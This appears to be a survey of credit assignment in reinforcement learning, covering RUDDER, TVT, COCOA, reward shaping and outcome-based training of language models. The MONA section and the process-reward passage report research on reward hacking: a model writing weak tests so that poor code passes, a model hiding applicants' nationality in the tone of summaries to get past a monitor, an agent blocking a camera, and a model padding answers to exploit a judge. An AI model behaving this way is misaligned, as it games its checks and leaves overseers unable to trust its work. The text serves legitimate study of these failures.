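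Suppose a robot arm moves three objects to their places, in any of the six orders with equal probability. If the relabelled goal is the arrangement after one move, it shows which object the arm moved first, which is 1.6 bits of information. The final arrangement is the same for all six orders, so it gives no information about the first move. Zhou and colleagues proved that if the recorded behaviour depends only on the current state, then among the states that follow an action, a later one never contains more information about the action than an earlier one.

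They also proved a limit on how much a trained policy can depend on its goal. Let D be the distance between the trained policy and one that ignores the goal (their total variation distance), Δ the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values for a state and goal, and α a setting that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Then

average of D² ≤ (average of Δ²) / (8α²) + I(A; G | S).

The last term is the information that the goal G gives about the action A in state S. If rewards are discounted and the only reward is for reaching the goal, Δ also shrinks with distance. Imitation uses no Q-values, so only the information term applies to it.

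In the experiments, a perfect planner gave the trained policy a series of nearby subgoals, so the test was equally hard for every policy. Policies trained by imitation did much worse when their training examples included more distant goals, while policies trained by reinforcement learning declined less. The theorem alone does not imply this decline, since a policy could in principle ignore distant goals and still respond to near ones. But the networks became less sensitive to goals at every distance.

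To remedy this, Zhou and colleagues first trained a policy only on near goals. They then trained a second policy on goals at all distances, while making its actions respond to small changes in the input as the first policy's did. This improved performance across a set of 16 environments, most of all in tasks with several objects. The improvement supports their explanation, because the remedy acts directly on the sensitivity the networks had lost.

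### Monte Carlo learning and unrelated rewards

A Monte Carlo return reaches the first door in a single update. Its weakness is variance, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe with a formula. If V(s,a) is the variance of the return after action a in state s, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action,

V(s,a) = variance of the next reward + γ² × [average of V(s′,a′) + variance of Q(s′,a′)].

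The average of V(s′,a′) adds the randomness of all later steps. TD learning omits this term because it replaces the later rewards with an estimate that stays fixed during the update.

Suppose the first door still decides whether the agent gets 20 coins at the exit, but each later door also gives a random number of coins that doesn't depend on the agent's choices. The table shows how many random walks the agent needs before the gap in average coins between the two first doors reaches two standard errors.

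| Later doors | Random coins behind each | Walks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | none | 2 |
| 99 | none | 2 |
| 9 | 0 or 10 | 9 |
| 99 | 0 or 10 | 99 |
| 9 | 0 or 100 | 900 |

The longer corridor doesn't increase the number of walks this comparison needs if there are no random coins. With random coins, that number is proportional to their total variance, which is the variance per door times the number of doors. Making the gap eleven times longer therefore adds fewer walks than making the random coins ten times larger, which multiplies their variance by 100.

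Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, derived a similar relationship for methods that adjust a policy directly. They compare the squared size of the average update with the variance of single updates:

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ |average update|² / (C × variance of the unrelated rewards + variance without them).

C does not depend on the rewards. When unrelated rewards dominate the noise, doubling their variance halves the ratio, so the agent has to average over twice as many episodes.

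They tested this in *Active Visual Match*, where an agent first finds a coloured square in a two-room maze. It then spends 30 seconds, or about 450 steps, collecting apples, and gets a reward at the end for choosing the square of the same colour. When the apples were worth nothing, an agent with a good memory and a discount close to 1 learned to look for the square. When each apple was worth 1 point, it learned much more slowly. When each was worth 5 points, none of the ordinary agents learned to look for the square, although the delay was the same. In their version of Key-to-Door, even an LSTM could learn to fetch the key when the apple rewards varied little, but it did worse as they varied more.

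*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* found that delay did much less harm than the rarity of good actions. Its equations describe the average update over many episodes, so they leave out the variance of individual updates, which is the main harm that delay does to Monte Carlo methods. This limits what one can conclude from the result.

### RUDDER

Arjona-Medina and colleagues remove the delay by moving the reward. RUDDER works in five steps:

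1. The agent plays episodes, and the program stores those with surprising returns.
2. An LSTM learns to predict the final return at every step, from what has happened so far.
3. Each step receives the change in this prediction as its new reward. The first step receives the whole first prediction.
4. If the last prediction was wrong, the agent gets the difference as one extra reward at the end, so that the total still equals the real return.
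5. The agent learns from the new rewards with an ordinary algorithm, and the LSTM keeps learning as the policy changes.

In the corridor where only the first door counts, a perfect prediction rises to 20 after the agent goes right at the first door and stays there. The first door now pays 20 coins immediately and the exit pays nothing, so c falls from 10 to 1. In the payday corridor under random play, the prediction is 15.5 after the agent goes right at the first door, 15 if it then goes left, and 15.5 again if it goes right at the third. The new rewards are therefore 15.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Any right door now immediately pays one coin more than a left door.

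Three theorems support the method. They assume no discount.

1. The original task and the task with redistributed rewards have the same optimal policies.
2. Suppose the original task pays everything at the end, and the expected new reward depends only on the current and previous states and actions. For a given policy, the expected sum of future rewards is 0 after every step if and only if the expected new reward at each step is Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), where Q is the Q-value in the original task. A redistribution with this property is *optimal*.
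3. If the redistribution is optimal, an action's Q-value in the new task is simply its expected immediate reward. This equals its original Q-value minus an amount that depends only on the state, so all advantages stay the same.

The first theorem holds even if the LSTM predicts badly, because the total reward of each episode does not change. But it guarantees only that the best policy stays the best, not that the agent will find it sooner. The third theorem requires the correct differences in Q-values, which the LSTM has to learn from the same delayed returns. RUDDER therefore turns credit assignment into a prediction problem, much as Jia and colleagues' method does for recorded data. It still needs varied outcomes to learn from. In the implementation described in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), the LSTM does not start training until the agent has collected more than 256 episodes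 and seen at least two different returns.

On three small tasks designed to have long delays, RUDDER learned faster than TD(λ) and every other method it was compared with, and the advantage grew with the delay. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also added it to PPO on 52 Atari games. It had the higher final score in 29 of them and PPO alone in 23, a modest difference. In four games that they selected for their delayed rewards, the difference was much larger:

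| Game | Delay in frames | PPO with RUDDER | PPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 200 | 192 | 56 |
| Solaris | 122 | 1,827 | 616 |
| Venture | 150 | 1,350 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 272 | 4,770 | 1,616 |

These scores are averages over only three training runs. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards are not delayed, that the LSTM struggles with extremely long episodes, and that prediction errors can create misleading rewards.

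### Temporal Value Transport

Hung and colleagues used the agent's memory to decide where a reward should go. Their agent stores a summary of every step. When it later predicts its future reward, it searches these summaries and gives each a weight according to how relevant it seems. *Temporal Value Transport* (TVT) then changes the rewards before each training update:

1. Find the moments when the agent recalled something strongly, above a set threshold.
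2. Take the agent's prediction of future reward just after each of these moments.
3. Multiply the prediction by a constant (0.9 in one task) and by the weight of each remembered step, and add the result to that step's reward.
4. Leave out steps less than 1/(1 − γ) steps before the recall, since ordinary learning already covers them.

Suppose an agent in front of the door expects 10 points and recalls picking up the key with a weight of 0.8. With a scaling factor of 0.9, the step where it picked up the key gets an extra reward of 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2. The apples collected in between do not affect this amount. The agent can also use a short discount horizon and still learn from the reward at the door. With γ = 0.96, an ordinary agent would multiply a reward 450 steps away by about 0.00000001.

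TVT solved Active Visual Match with the 5-point apples, and it also succeeded when the apple phase lasted 60 seconds. In Key-to-Door, its learning targets in the first phase had nearly a hundred times less variance than the full returns. TVT also solved a five-phase task in which the agent needed a key to open a door and see the colour it had to match at the end.

TVT has no counterpart to RUDDER's first theorem. It adds reward instead of moving it, and a memory can help predict a reward even if the remembered event didn't help cause it. On a set of ordinary tasks, the agent mostly did as well with TVT as without it, but did slightly worse on one. The agent also has to pick up the key by chance a few times before it has anything useful to recall.

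### COCOA

Hindsight credit assignment, described earlier, estimates how much more likely an action becomes once one knows which state followed. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, showed that this often fails to filter out unrelated rewards. Their alternative, *counterfactual contribution analysis* (COCOA), looks back from the reward itself. The contribution of action a in state s to a later reward r is

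w(s,a,r) = h(a|s,r) / π(a|s) − 1,

where h(a|s,r) is the probability that the agent took action a, given that it later received r. A contribution of 0 means that the action made no difference to the chance of this reward.

Suppose an agent picks up a key half the time, then collects apples worth 45 points on average, and gets 20 points at the door if it has the key. Each later state shows whether the agent has the key. If credit is based on these states, h for picking up the key is 1 or 0, so w is +1 or −1, and the apples count as if the key had affected them. Picking up the key then gets a credit of 45 + 20 = 65 from an average episode with the key and −45 from an average episode without it. Apples are equally likely with and without the key, so COCOA gives them a w of 0, and the key's credit is 20 in episodes with the key and 0 in the others. Both methods average +10, the correct advantage,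 but the state-based credits vary much more between episodes.

If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, looking back from states is no better than *REINFORCE*, the basic Monte Carlo method, which makes actions more or less likely in proportion to the return that followed. Meulemans and colleagues proved that COCOA's update is correct on average if the contributions are exact and it looks back from something that fully determines the distribution of the reward. They also proved that when rewards come only at the last step and learning happens only at the first, looking back from the reward gives the lowest variance of these options and REINFORCE the highest.

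In a simplified Key-to-Door task with 100 steps between the key and the door, COCOA with exact contributions learned almost immediately, as fast as a method given the true Q-values, while the state-based version did barely better than REINFORCE. COCOA also learned fastest when neural networks estimated the contributions. As the distance between key and door increased, its signal-to-noise ratio stayed roughly stable while those of the other methods fell.

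The method depends on telling rewards apart. When Meulemans and colleagues gave the treasure the same value as one of the apples, the basic version performed noticeably worse. A version that learned to recognise the rewarding objects did not have this problem. However, if every state has a unique reward, looking back from the reward is no better than looking back from the state.

### Noisy immediate rewards and R-HCA

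COCOA applies these contributions only to later rewards. For the reward that immediately follows an action, it uses REINFORCE, so a lucky reward makes that action more likely even if the action did not affect it. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) showed how much harm this can do.

The first test by Ramesh and colleagues was a 50-step version of the umbrella task, in which only the first action matters. That action determines whether the last reward is −0.02 or +0.02. Every earlier step gives a random reward of −0.08 or +0.12, so the return has a standard deviation of about 0.7, or 17 times the difference the agent has to detect. COCOA learned slowly even with the exact hindsight probabilities.

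The correction, *R-HCA*, treats the immediate reward like all the others, so a reward that gives no information about the action has no effect on the policy. In a one-step task with two actions, whose rewards averaged −0.5 and +0.5 with a standard deviation of 5, R-HCA reduced the variance of the updates from 5.99 to 0.11.

Ramesh and colleagues proved that, with exact hindsight probabilities, R-HCA never has a higher variance than COCOA in one-step tasks or in tasks that give a reward only at the last step. In other tasks, its variance can be higher. In one example, an immediate reward offsets part of the variation in later rewards, and the variance is 44.4 for R-HCA and 36.2 for COCOA.

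They also compared both methods with an *actor-critic* method, which trains a policy (the actor) using learned value estimates (the critic). In their game Planned Catch, a fruit falls for 39 steps, and the agent gets +1 for catching it and −1 for missing it. The paddle freezes after a set number of steps, so an earlier freeze lengthens the delay between the last useful action and the result. The agent also gets a random reward of plus or minus a fixed amount at every step before the end.

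With random rewards of ±1.5 and the paddle frozen after 4 steps, the actor-critic method failed almost entirely, while R-HCA did well. When the paddle stayed free until the end, the two were about equal. With random rewards of ±0.5, the actor-critic method was the best at nearly every freezing time. Hindsight was therefore worthwhile only when a long delay was combined with a lot of noise, and R-HCA did not gain much when the task became easier.

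The actor-critic method was also slightly faster at balancing a pole, where every step brings a reward, and much better in Lunar Lander, where rewards for speed, tilt and leg contact arrive throughout the descent. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the hindsight model could not identify which action was responsible for each reward because there were so many influences on it. They suggest using hindsight only at the steps where it is likely to help, and TD learning at the others.

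## When adding dense rewards helps and when it harms

RUDDER and TVT use experience to move reward closer to the action that led to it. A designer who knows something about the task can do this in advance by adding rewards for signs of progress. This is called *reward shaping*, and it is the usual way to make a sparse reward dense, but it can also teach the agent the wrong behavior.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

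Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with an agent moving along a short row of cells. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If each move towards the goal also earns 3 extra points, moving forward and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so an agent that keeps doing this will eventually earn more than one that goes to the goal. Slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar risk in robot soccer, where rewards for getting the ball can outweigh the reward for scoring.

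### Extra rewards that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. A move from s to s′ then brings an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the row of cells, suppose there is no discount and the potential rises by 3 with each cell. Shaping adds 3 points to a move forward and subtracts 3 from a move back, so the two moves together lose 2 points, the same as without shaping.

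The extra rewards cancel in the same way along any path. Over T steps, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, multiplied by the same power of γ, so the two terms cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent cannot change that because it is already in s₀. The same argument works from any later state, so shaping lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s). This leaves the advantages and the best policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of extra reward for single moves would change the best policy in some task.

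The condition on the final state matters when episodes have a time limit. Suppose the exit of a maze gives a reward of 5, and the cell next to it has a potential of 8. An agent that stands in that cell until time runs out ends with a potential of 8, so it does better than one that leaves. In *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) describe an existing remedy, which is to set the potential to 0 at the end of every episode, even one cut off by the time limit. They also prove that, without this remedy, shaping still ranks policies correctly if they all reach the goal in time.

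### What a perfect potential would do

Now let the potential of each state be its true value under the best policy, V*(s). The expected shaped reward for taking action a in state s is

average of [r + γV*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s).

This is the action's advantage under the best policy. It is 0 for the greedy action and negative for any worse one, so the next reward shows which action is best and the task's c is 1.

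In the jackpot corridor, V* is 20 until the agent makes a mistake and 0 afterwards. If V* is used as the potential, the agent loses 20 coins as soon as it picks a wrong door for the first time. A right door gives a reward of zero, even at the exit, where the 20-coin jackpot cancels the drop in potential from 20 to 0. An agent that changes its choice at a door only after a penalty finds the whole route in at most eleven episodes. But to set this potential, the designer has to know the ten right doors, which is what the agent was supposed to learn.

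Even this perfect potential doesn't help every algorithm. GORP compares whole returns from the same state, and shaping shifts all of them by the same amount, so in the jackpot corridor H_eff stays at about 10 even though c falls from 10 to 1. Only an agent that uses the earlier rewards learns faster. Canonaco and colleagues proved a related result for methods that adjust a policy directly, where the potential acts as a *baseline*, a number subtracted from the return. Subtracting it can reduce the variance of the updates but does not change their average.

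Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for Q-learning and similar methods, an agent with shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose initial Q-values are higher by the potential. Shaping therefore gives the agent a first guess at the values. Adding a constant to every potential except the final one leaves the best policy unchanged but has the same effect as raising all the initial Q-values. Untried actions then look better than they are, so the agent is more likely to try them. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed that the benefit of shaping depends on the initial Q-values and the task's own rewards, and that shifting the potential by a constant can increase it.

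### Potentials from partial knowledge

A rough potential can still speed up learning. Ng and colleagues tested shaping in a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and each move had a 20% chance of going in a random direction. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for the failed moves. Both this potential and one half as large sped up learning, though the smaller one was a much worse estimate of the true values.

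Canonaco and colleagues got their potential by solving a simpler version of the task. For an eight-room maze, they treated each room as a single state and calculated the optimal values for that smaller task. An agent using these values as potentials learned better in the full maze than one using an earlier method, which needed twice the computation to avoid the time-limit problem.

The agent can also learn the potential as it trains, so the designer does not have to know the right values in advance. Like TD learning, this approach uses the agent's current estimates to improve later ones. *SLOPE* (2026) describes a method of this kind that learned faster than the alternatives on tasks with sparse rewards. A simplified version also sped up learning on eight tasks whose rewards were already dense.

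Learned rewards are less reliable when the data contain little good behaviour. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) tested a method that learns dense rewards from recorded episodes. When the recordings showed random behaviour, agents trained with the learned rewards did better than agents trained with the original delayed rewards in seven of 13 settings, about the same in four and worse in two. When the recordings included a few near-expert episodes, agents did well in ten of the 13 settings, scoring not far below agents that received every reward immediately.

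Laud and DeJong's walking robot learned faster the more often it received extra rewards. They attribute this to the designer's knowledge, which shortened the reward horizon. But they had chosen the best shaping formula from their earlier work, so the experiment shows that good extra rewards can speed up learning, but not that dense rewards do so in general.

### Larger gaps and shorter horizons

Many different reward functions lead to the same best policy, and Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, asked which of them let an agent learn it fastest. They generated about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a lava cell, and 5,000 of these led to the best policy they wanted. Q-learning learned that policy at very different speeds across the 5,000.

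They focused on two properties of a reward function. The *action gap* is the difference in Q-value between the best action and the second best. When it is large, estimation errors are less likely to change which action looks best. The *subjective discount* is roughly the lowest γ at which the intended policy is still the best one. If it is low, the agent can choose correctly without giving much weight to distant rewards. In the grid, rewards with a low subjective discount reliably led to fast learning.

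Sowerby and colleagues also wrote a program that finds the reward function with the largest action gap for a chosen subjective discount. An intermediate subjective discount worked best, so the shortest possible horizon was not ideal. The program requires knowing the intended policy in advance, much as a perfect potential requires knowing the true values. The group used the program to test three principles of reward design, mainly in a chain of 60 cells with γ = 0.95.

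The first principle is to penalise each step instead of only rewarding the goal. Suppose the agent wastes one move in the first cell. With a reward of +1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, the goal is worth about 0.0485 from there, and reaching it one step later reduces this by 5%, or 0.0024. With a penalty of 1 per step, the wasted move adds another penalty at the end of the walk, which is worth −0.0485 now. The action gap is therefore 20 times larger. (The penalty is not just an empty constant here, since the agent can avoid it by finishing sooner.)

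Step penalties also improve exploration. If all Q-values start at 0, each penalty makes the action the agent just tried look worse than untried ones. Koenig and Simmons showed in 1993 that learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states when only the goal brings a reward. With step penalties, it grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

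The second principle is that subgoal rewards should rise towards the final goal. Sowerby and colleagues put a subgoal in every third cell. When every subgoal had the same reward, the agent learned more slowly than it did without subgoals, when it received only a penalty of 1 per step and a reward of 1 at the goal. Rising rewards sped up learning, and the subjective discount was 0.823 instead of 0.951.

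The third principle is to use a dense reward only if it is well designed. Giving each cell its own reward lowered the subjective discount to 0.21. The program made all the rewards before the goal negative so that the agent would not prefer collecting them to reaching the goal. A different dense reward, with an action gap near 0, made learning much slower.

### Rewards that come as often but teach less

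Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, compared sparse and dense rewards in the same game. The agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so the agent has to find it by trial and error and remember it. This table gives the success rates for two types of network with memory, averaged over ten runs:

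| Reward | GRU | RetNet |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse: 1 point at the goal | 14% | 16% |
| Dense: 0.1 points for progress along the path | 31% | 75% |
| Dense but irrelevant: a tiny reward for re-entering known cells | 3% | 7% |
| Penalty: a small loss for each step off the path | 0% | 0% |

Rewarding progress helped both networks because it taught them which steps to remember. Agents that received irrelevant rewards for re-entering a cell did worse than those with only the sparse reward. The comparison was meant to match how often the two kinds of reward came, but it didn't match their size, since re-entering a cell earned less than a hundredth of what progress did.

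The penalty for stepping off the path did not change the best policy, because an agent that knows the path never incurs it. But the agents had to take wrong steps to find the path, and they learned instead to stay in cells they knew were safe until time ran out. When Malegaonkar and colleagues added a bonus for unfamiliar observations, RetNet's success rate rose from 0 to about 55%. Preserving the best policy, as potential-based shaping does, therefore does not guarantee that the agent will find it.

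In another of their tests, dense and sparse rewards worked about equally well. The agent saw ten symbols and had to repeat them in reverse order, and the episode ended at its first mistake. The GRU succeeded 91% of the time when it received points immediately after each correct symbol and 90% when it received the same total at the end. As in the delayed streak corridor, the total shows exactly where the agent made its first mistake.

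### When a sparse goal reward is enough

A dense reward can speed up learning but lead to a worse final policy. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated two-jointed arm to reach a target. One version penalised the arm's distance from the target at every step and gave 1 point for each step on the target. Another rewarded only steps on the target. In a third, called *minimum-time*, the arm lost 1 point per step until it stopped at the target. This penalty is the same at every step whatever the arm does, so the total reward depends only on the length of the episode.

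They trained 30 agents on each version. The agents with the distance reward learned fastest, while those with the minimum-time reward learned slowest and varied most. But the final minimum-time policies reached the target about three times as fast on the easier task and twice as fast on the harder one. They also stayed on the target longer. On the harder task, they scored higher on the distance reward than agents trained on it. However, the versions differed in more than density. Only the minimum-time task required the arm to come almost to a stop, and its episodes ended at the target instead of running for a fixed 1,000 steps.

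Vasan and colleagues found that they could predict whether minimum-time training would work by counting how often an untrained agent hits the target by chance. They considered ten hits in 20,000 steps to be enough. The time limit affects this count. A longer limit gives the agent more time to find the target, but it can also leave the agent stuck somewhere unhelpful for longer. One robot arm with an untrained policy averaged 13 hits with a six-second limit and about eight with a 30-second limit.

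After choosing time limits this way, they trained four real robots from camera images, with a reward of −1 at every step. All four learned their tasks in 60,000 to 160,000 steps, and the longest run took about four and a half hours of robot experience. On the two robot arms, the final policies were slightly faster than those trained with a dense reward.

Later comparisons also suggest that dense rewards matter most when success is rare at the start. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a model that solves puzzles by generating videos. When the model was rewarded only for complete success, its success rate on mazes rose from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps, but its success rate on FlowFree, another puzzle, only went from 2.4% to 2.5%. Partial credit for getting parts of the solution right gives the model something to learn from before it can solve whole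 puzzles. This fits the theory in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, where learning time grows exponentially with the initial distance from a small target, but learning is fast once the agent gets close.

A dense reward is not always needed for good final performance. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn crystals to a target orientation. It learned more slowly with only a penalty of 1 per step and 100 points at the target than with extra rewards for each turn, but it performed equally well in the end. *AtomicRL* (2026) reports that, with one training method for robots, rewards for completing parts of a task worked better than denser rewards for progress. Dense rewards helped most while the robot rarely succeeded, but later they could draw it towards local gains. The method therefore gradually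 reduces them during training so that final success counts for more.

### A short horizon for safety

Designers usually shorten the horizon to speed up learning, but a shorter horizon can also limit what an agent learns. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit to prevent some forms of *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In a hack that takes several steps, an agent might weaken the test that will judge its work, then do poor work that passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages the first step because it leads to a higher reward later.

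MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on

immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

Here, approval is a judgement of how useful an action will be later, made without seeing what it leads to. Training with approval is equivalent to setting γ to 0 and adding a shaping reward, but unlike potential-based shaping, this reward is meant to change the best policy. If approval equalled the true value of everything that followed, the agent would learn the same plans as ordinary training, including the hacks. But if the overseer sees no reason to approve of a hack's first step, the agent has no incentive to take it.

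Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for the correctness of the tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that poor code could easily pass. MONA used the same rewards, but the reward for passing the tests did not affect how the model learned to write them. The model trained with MONA earned a lower training reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

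In the second environment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made decisions from the summaries. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one example, it described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and unfavourably for an English one. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality did not prevent this. With MONA, the model reached about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its performance.

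The third environment was a grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box falling in. With a long horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box so it could score with both. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended. Farquhar and colleagues also added random errors to the approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but too long a horizon brought back the hack. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizons gave good performance without the hack.

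The main drawback of MONA is that the agent will not learn good plans whose value the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", a Go move that experts at first took for a mistake. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems. MONA also does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised the test cases and returned the expected answers.

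MONA also fails if the approval depends on what actually happens next. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a fixed copy of the decision model and used the result as the approval. The summary-writing model again learned to signal nationality through tone, because this led the fixed copy to make decisions that earned more reward.

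## Language models trained on final outcomes

A language model can write 20,000 tokens to solve a mathematics problem and receive a single score at the end, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score doesn't show which of the 20,000 choices mattered, and an agent that chose its tokens at random would almost never receive a 1. Yet training on such scores works well enough that developers now use it widely. This raises the question of how much they would gain from assigning credit to individual steps or tokens.

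### What counts as a step

The smallest action a language model can take is to write one token, and the state is then all the text so far. A *reasoning step* is a longer unit, such as one line of a derivation. For an agent that uses tools, the natural unit is a *turn*, which is everything the model writes before it gets the next response from a website, a program or another tool. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, gives typical lengths:

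| Task | Tokens per episode | Steps or turns per episode |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 200–800 | 3–10 reasoning steps |
| Competition mathematics | 10,000–30,000 or more | 20–100 reasoning steps |
| Household tasks and online shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5,000–30,000 | 5–20 turns |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 100,000–500,000 or more | 20–100 turns or more |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 200,000–1,000,000 | 50–100 turns |

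How far an action's effects reach, c, depends on what we count as an action. Suppose an answer has 12,000 tokens in 40 reasoning steps, is scored only at the end, and has an opening that affects whether it is right. Then c is 12,000 if each action is a token, 40 if it is a reasoning step, and 1 if it is the whole answer, or turn. The wait for the score is the same in all three cases, so a c counted in tokens is not comparable to one counted in turns.

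A coarser unit doesn't make the score more informative either. Treating the whole answer as one action removes the delay, but the agent then has an astronomical number of actions to choose from. The unit does matter for TD learning, which would have to pass the score back through 12,000 estimates with the finer unit and 40 with the coarser one.

### The same advantage for every token

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now the usual algorithm for this kind of training, assigns credit to whole answers. It samples several answers to the same question and scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the answer gets that same advantage.

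Suppose the model writes four answers and two are right. The average score and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every token in the right answers gets +1 and every token in the wrong ones gets −1. If a right answer contains a 300-token false start, all 300 tokens get +1. If a wrong answer contains nine correct steps and then a mistake, the correct steps also get −1.

These errors tend to cancel over many answers. Suppose the model uses a good method in half its answers and a poor one in the rest, with success rates of 75% and 25%. If successful answers get an advantage of +1 and failed ones −1, the good method averages 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 and the poor one −0.5, while a choice of wording that makes no difference averages 0. The gap between the methods reaches two standard errors after about 12 answers. GRPO therefore assigns credit to single decisions, but it may need a very large number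 of answers to detect a small effect.

### DeepSeek-R1 and process reward models

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek first made R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without any examples of worked reasoning. Simple rules set the rewards by checking whether the final answer matched the correct answer or the code ran correctly, and whether the output had the right format.

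R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. To fix this, DeepSeek started again with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected text (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The resulting model, R1, did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. Because R1 also learned from the examples and selected text, R1-Zero is clearer evidence that outcome scores alone can be enough to teach reasoning.

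DeepSeek had also tried *process reward models*, which score each reasoning step. One way to train such a model, which Zhang describes, is to sample several continuations from each step and label the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. The model then learns to predict these labels. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) relates why DeepSeek gave up on the idea:

- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
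- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A model that is trained to please another model learns to exploit its mistakes, and retraining the judge to keep up complicates the whole process.

The third problem can arise even when most of the scores are reasonable. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the reward is their sum, the model receives 1.9. It can raise this to 6.4 by adding five trivial steps that score 0.9 each, without correcting the mistake in the third step. PURE, a 2025 method in Zhang's survey, values a solution by the lowest score among its remaining steps, so adding trivial steps doesn't increase the value.

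DeepSeek decided against scoring individual steps because a judge of single steps is hard to build and trust. Finer credit could still help, and several later methods derive it from outcomes, without a judge. R1-Zero shows that outcome scores were enough to train a strong model, but it leaves open whether finer credit would have achieved the same result with fewer answers.

### How pretraining makes success common enough

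R1-Zero had a large head start over the agents in earlier sections because it started from a pretrained model. A string of 100 random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰ chance of matching a particular answer, while a pretrained model might solve the same problem a quarter of the time. At that rate, 68% of groups of four answers include both right and wrong ones. Only these mixed groups provide a training signal for GRPO, because every advantage is 0 when all four answers get the same score. In terms of the effective horizon, pretraining replaces random play with a starting policy that often succeeds.

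Training on final outcomes can work even when the model rarely succeeds at first. ALFWorld is a text-based simulation of household tasks, such as cooling an apple and putting it on a table. In *GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren et al., 2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 4.1% of these tasks before training. If every task had this success rate, a group of eight attempts would include at least one success 28% of the time. GRPO raised the model's success rate to 71.1% in 150 updates.

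Longer training may further raise the scores of models trained only on outcomes. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 85.9% for a model of the same size trained with only whole-episode credit for up to 300 updates. Finer credit does not always help. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, GRPO answered 34% correctly, compared with 32% and 13% for two earlier methods with finer credit. The paper's own method reached 39%.

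As in the jackpot corridor, finer credit derived from outcomes can't help until an attempt succeeds.

### Restarting from intermediate steps

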